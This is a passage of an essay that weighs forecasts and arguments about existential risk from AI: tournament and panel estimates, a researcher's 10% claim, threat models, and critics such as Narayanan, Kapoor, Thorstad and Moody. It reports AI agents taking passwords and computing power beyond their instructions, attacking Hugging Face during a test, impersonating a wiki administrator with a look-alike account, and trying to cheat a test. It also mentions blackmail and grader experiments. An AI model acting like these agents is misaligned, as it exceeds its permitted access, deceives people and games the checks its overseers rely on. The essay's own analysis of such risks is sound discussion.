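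Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

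That seems to give the worried group limited support, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

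For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute put new questions to a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the July attack. The paper defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, those figures rise to 1% and 10%. People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe may therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress.

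The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The superforecasters mainly doubted the scale of the harm, so being sceptical about extinction doesn't necessarily mean thinking AI is safe.

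Even professional forecasters can misdescribe what they measured. In an earlier report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. It had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

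| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

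These rows measure different things. A takeover that left people alive but powerless would count in the first and in none of the others.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates vary much less than people's do, but they are far from independent because the models were trained on much of the same human writing.

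### One researcher's 10%

The estimate that reached the most people in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he was talking about future systems and called the risk from existing models "low". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to create modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate, according to Semafor.

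Hubinger sees unreleased models and their failures, which most of the researchers in Grace's survey do not. But Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. The estimate also depends on how governments, armies and rival companies would behave over ten years, and an alignment researcher has no special knowledge of that. Hubinger gave no calculation that others could check.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is, and give no estimate of their own. That seems the sounder choice for a scientific review, because the published estimates depend so much on how the question is worded and who answers it.

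### No precedent

Critics who call these estimates speculative may be making different complaints. The simplest is that an existential catastrophe has never happened. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, take the risk seriously but accept this point. Without a precedent, arguments about such a catastrophe have to be theoretical, and nobody can verify a guess about when or how it might come.

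The events of 2026 are precedents for agents breaking into computers, but nobody lost control of anything that mattered to a whole society, so a catastrophe of that kind still has no precedent. That is a poor reason to stop thinking about the danger. Governments try to work out what a full nuclear war would do, even though one has never happened.

Researchers can avoid claiming to know the future by stating their assumptions. Bales (2025) does this in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* with a threat model, a systematic account of how one kind of catastrophe could happen. He compares it to the way NASA studies a space mission, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to investigate without having to prove that any of them will happen.

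Bales asks whether AI could cause a catastrophe even if power stayed divided among many governments and companies, change remained slow enough for people to follow, and nobody built an agent like the insatiable paperclip maker. In his model it could, because ordinary harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and mass unemployment could make one another worse. As a hypothetical example, a cyberattack on hospitals would do more damage in a country where fake news reports had already destroyed trust in official advice.

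Bales assumes that no agents are insatiable, so someone who rejects the whole argument about power-seeking still has to address his model. He acknowledges that he looks only at how things might go wrong and leaves out, for example, the chance that AI will strengthen computer security more than it helps attackers. His paper therefore gives a reason to investigate the risk but doesn't estimate its probability.

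### Has anyone made a prediction that could fail?

A theory of danger that fits any outcome is useless as a warning. Karger and colleagues' findings lend some support to this complaint, because the most worried participants gave their most extreme estimates for the dates that nobody could check.

But some early predictions can be checked. In 2008, Omohundro argued that an AI with a goal as harmless as playing chess would have reason to break into other machines and gather resources. In July 2026, agents working on a hacking exercise collected passwords and computing power that their instructions never mentioned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares that year's incidents with a list of warning signs for loss of control and finds several matches, including the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

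Some of those matches are loose. The institute calls one of Anthropic's incidents a clear case of unauthorised acquisition, although Claude's instructions set no limits on access and told it that it had no internet connection. If the predicted sign is broad enough to include that incident, it will appear often. The prediction about survival fits the evidence less well. Some of the July agents gave up their own runs to help others, and METR found no agent outside artificial tests that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

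Old predictions are also hard to score because they can come true for reasons other than the ones given for them. An agent might behave as Omohundro expected because it worked out that access was useful, or because its training data included stories in which AI systems do this. The behaviour would be dangerous in either case, but only the first explanation would support his reasoning.

People who worry about AI correctly predicted that agents would take access and resources for unrelated tasks, so it is no longer fair to say they predict nothing. They have no comparable success to support their claim that damage could grow into catastrophe, and most of them haven't said what evidence would make them give it up. Dated forecasts of smaller disasters would help, because people can check how they turn out. For example, the expert panel thought that if a major AI-driven harm event happens by 2050,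 it is as likely as not to come by 2035. Combined with the 62% estimate for such an event by 2050, that gives about a 31% chance by 2035.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have offered a rival forecast as well as criticism. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed societies. On this view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

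Their essay had concentrated on what happens when AI comes into wide use, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In September, they admitted in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, because they had made too little of how uneven its abilities are.

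They also now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures to prevent loss of control, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still disagree with much of the AI safety community about priorities, because they would put extra money into control, which restricts and monitors an agent, before alignment, which changes the agent itself. Neither approach would stop a criminal from deliberately running a harmful agent, which is one reason they also want defences against specific dangers.

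These concessions weaken the claim that ordinary precautions would arrive in time. But Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast, that trouble would become visible while it was still fairly harmless, has held so far. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make the essay false. A hidden group of agents that did serious damage before anyone noticed would be much better evidence against it.

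### Does software have motives?

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word "rogue" unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of intent suits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and the company look less responsible.

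In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the writer Cal Newport argues that an agent's written reasoning is more likely to be an after-the-fact rationalisation of its output, based on familiar plots from its training data, than a record of its motives. If he is right, the intentions researchers find in transcripts may not be the agent's actual motives.

Newport has a good point about transcripts, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it withdrew its first account of what Claude had believed. But the results of several of the best experiments don't depend on a model's reasoning or what it wrote about itself. In the blackmail and grader tests, researchers changed the model's situation or beliefs and counted its actions.

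The danger also does not require anything like human desire, since an incentive can exist without craving. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that people fear a machine that wants things more than one that knows a lot. But Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes a danger without any craving. A powerful person states a wish, something carries it out very fast, and the result comes as a surprise. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, similarly says that the system developed no motive and was only trying to cheat on a test, yet he calls the attack a wake-up call and expects more like it.

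Moody's own article shows how hard the language is to avoid. He describes agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They made an account with almost the same name as the administrator's, replacing a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Moody says that the agents impersonated humans, and it is hard to think of a better verb. The false account existed whether or not journalists call the agents "rogue". His complaint is fair about headlines and about claims that a model has a will to survive, but since 2025 it has become much weaker against claims about what agents did and under what conditions.

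### Too many steps

Vold and Harris set out the classic argument as a series of premises. It combines Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the claim that people could build an AI with a decisive advantage over them and might then be unable to control it. The conclusion is only that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence, which could be true even if this is very unlikely to happen.

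The claim about a decisive advantage traditionally depends on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Vold and Harris collect several ways this could stall. Each improvement might be harder to make than the one before, the hardware might run out, or designers might give the system no reason to improve itself. One sceptic they quote, Yoshua Bengio, speculated in 2015 that all forms of intelligence might run into a "wall" of growing complexity. His judgement has since changed a great deal, and he is now one of the best-known people warning about AI.

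Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires putting a probability on every step of the argument, as Carlsmith did. Thorstad, the most persistent critic of such estimates, argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that published estimates of existential risk often go well beyond the evidence, and that the highest ones tend to concern the dangers that are hardest to study. Estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) fit this pattern. He put existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, which astronomers can track, and about 1 in 10 from AI.

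The pattern could arise even if the estimates are sound, because humanity has survived asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, which limits how dangerous they can be, but has no such record with advanced AI. Still, Thorstad is right that a high estimate in a field with little evidence may reflect the views of the person making it more than the size of the danger.

Recent evidence has made the early steps more certain. If each of six steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 1.6%, but once the first two have happened, the chance of the other four is about 6%. It now seems clear that developers can produce agents with goals they did not intend, and that such agents will sometimes attack outsiders. Nobody has shown that an agent could keep its gains against determined opposition, let alone disempower humanity. The charge that the argument strings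 together guesses is therefore weaker than it was in 2024 for the first half of the argument, but about as strong as before for the second half.

### Attention for present harms

Some critics are more concerned with how the forecasts affect public debate than with whether they are right. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for hardly asking where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that people who build AI must know best. It argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that even warnings of doom advertise the power of the industry's products. The linguist Emily Bender adds that people inside the industry are believed too readily, while its critics are ignored or labelled "sceptics".

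The complaint about the press is justified. News outlets around the world reported a personal estimate with no published reasoning, while the much more careful panel forecasts from a few months earlier got far less attention. Attention is also limited. When a legislature spends an hour on superintelligence, it has one less hour for chatbots that harm children, which Marcus lists among the problems companies have left until too late.

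But the incidents of 2026 made present and future dangers harder to separate. Hugging Face was actually harmed, and the same weak oversight that exposed it could allow far more harm with a stronger model. Alarm about rogue AI has not stopped California from suing OpenAI under ordinary laws. Efforts to address present and future dangers compete most directly when a remedy helps with only one of them. Research on aligning superintelligence does little for a child using a chatbot today, whereas making companies liable for their products might help with both.

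### A small chance of a vast loss

Defenders often answer these doubts by saying that the risk doesn't have to be likely to warrant concern. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance that within a decade somebody will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. It concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions, because we shouldn't neglect a credible danger of that size.

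The argument doesn't depend on unborn generations. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths:

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

One objection is that the 1% estimate has no basis. A commenter on the same argument, in *The basic argument for AI safety*, says there is little or no evidence that such technology is possible in the near future, since language models lack abilities it would need. Confidence of this kind has a bad record, as the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for the Mathematical Olympiad shows. But the post's 1% is the chance of developing technology that we can't be sure of surviving, not the chance of dying from it. If the technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone once developed, the expected deaths would fall a hundredfold to 800,000, which is still a great many people.

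Another objection is that the same reasoning would justify absurd actions. If a big enough loss justified acting on any probability, however small, you would have to give your savings to a stranger who threatened to kill a trillion people by magic. Techdirt hints at this objection by filing Moody's article under "Pascal's-AI-wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth betting on. The comparison is fair to people who lower their estimate to one in a billion when challenged and keep the same conclusion. But it is unfair to anyone who has evidence for a risk of 1% or more, since people buy insurance against much less likely events.

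Thorstad has a more surprising objection, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), to versions of the argument that do count future generations. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The number of centuries it can expect to survive is:

(1 − r) / r

With a constant risk of 20% a century, the expected number of future centuries is 4. Removing the risk from this century alone would raise that number to 5. With a constant risk of 1%, it would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher risk doesn't make this century's safety more valuable. A vast future is at stake only if the danger will soon pass. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 800 to 1,000.

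People who expect the danger to pass therefore need an argument for that as well. Some think that AI, once made safe, will protect people from all other dangers, but that forecast also has no precedent. The estimate of 80 million expected deaths doesn't depend on it, and is enough to justify a good deal of research and much better security at AI companies. It is harder to say whether it would justify halting AI development, because a halt would also do harm, including through any delay to new medicines, and the argument from a small chance of a vast loss doesn't include that harm.
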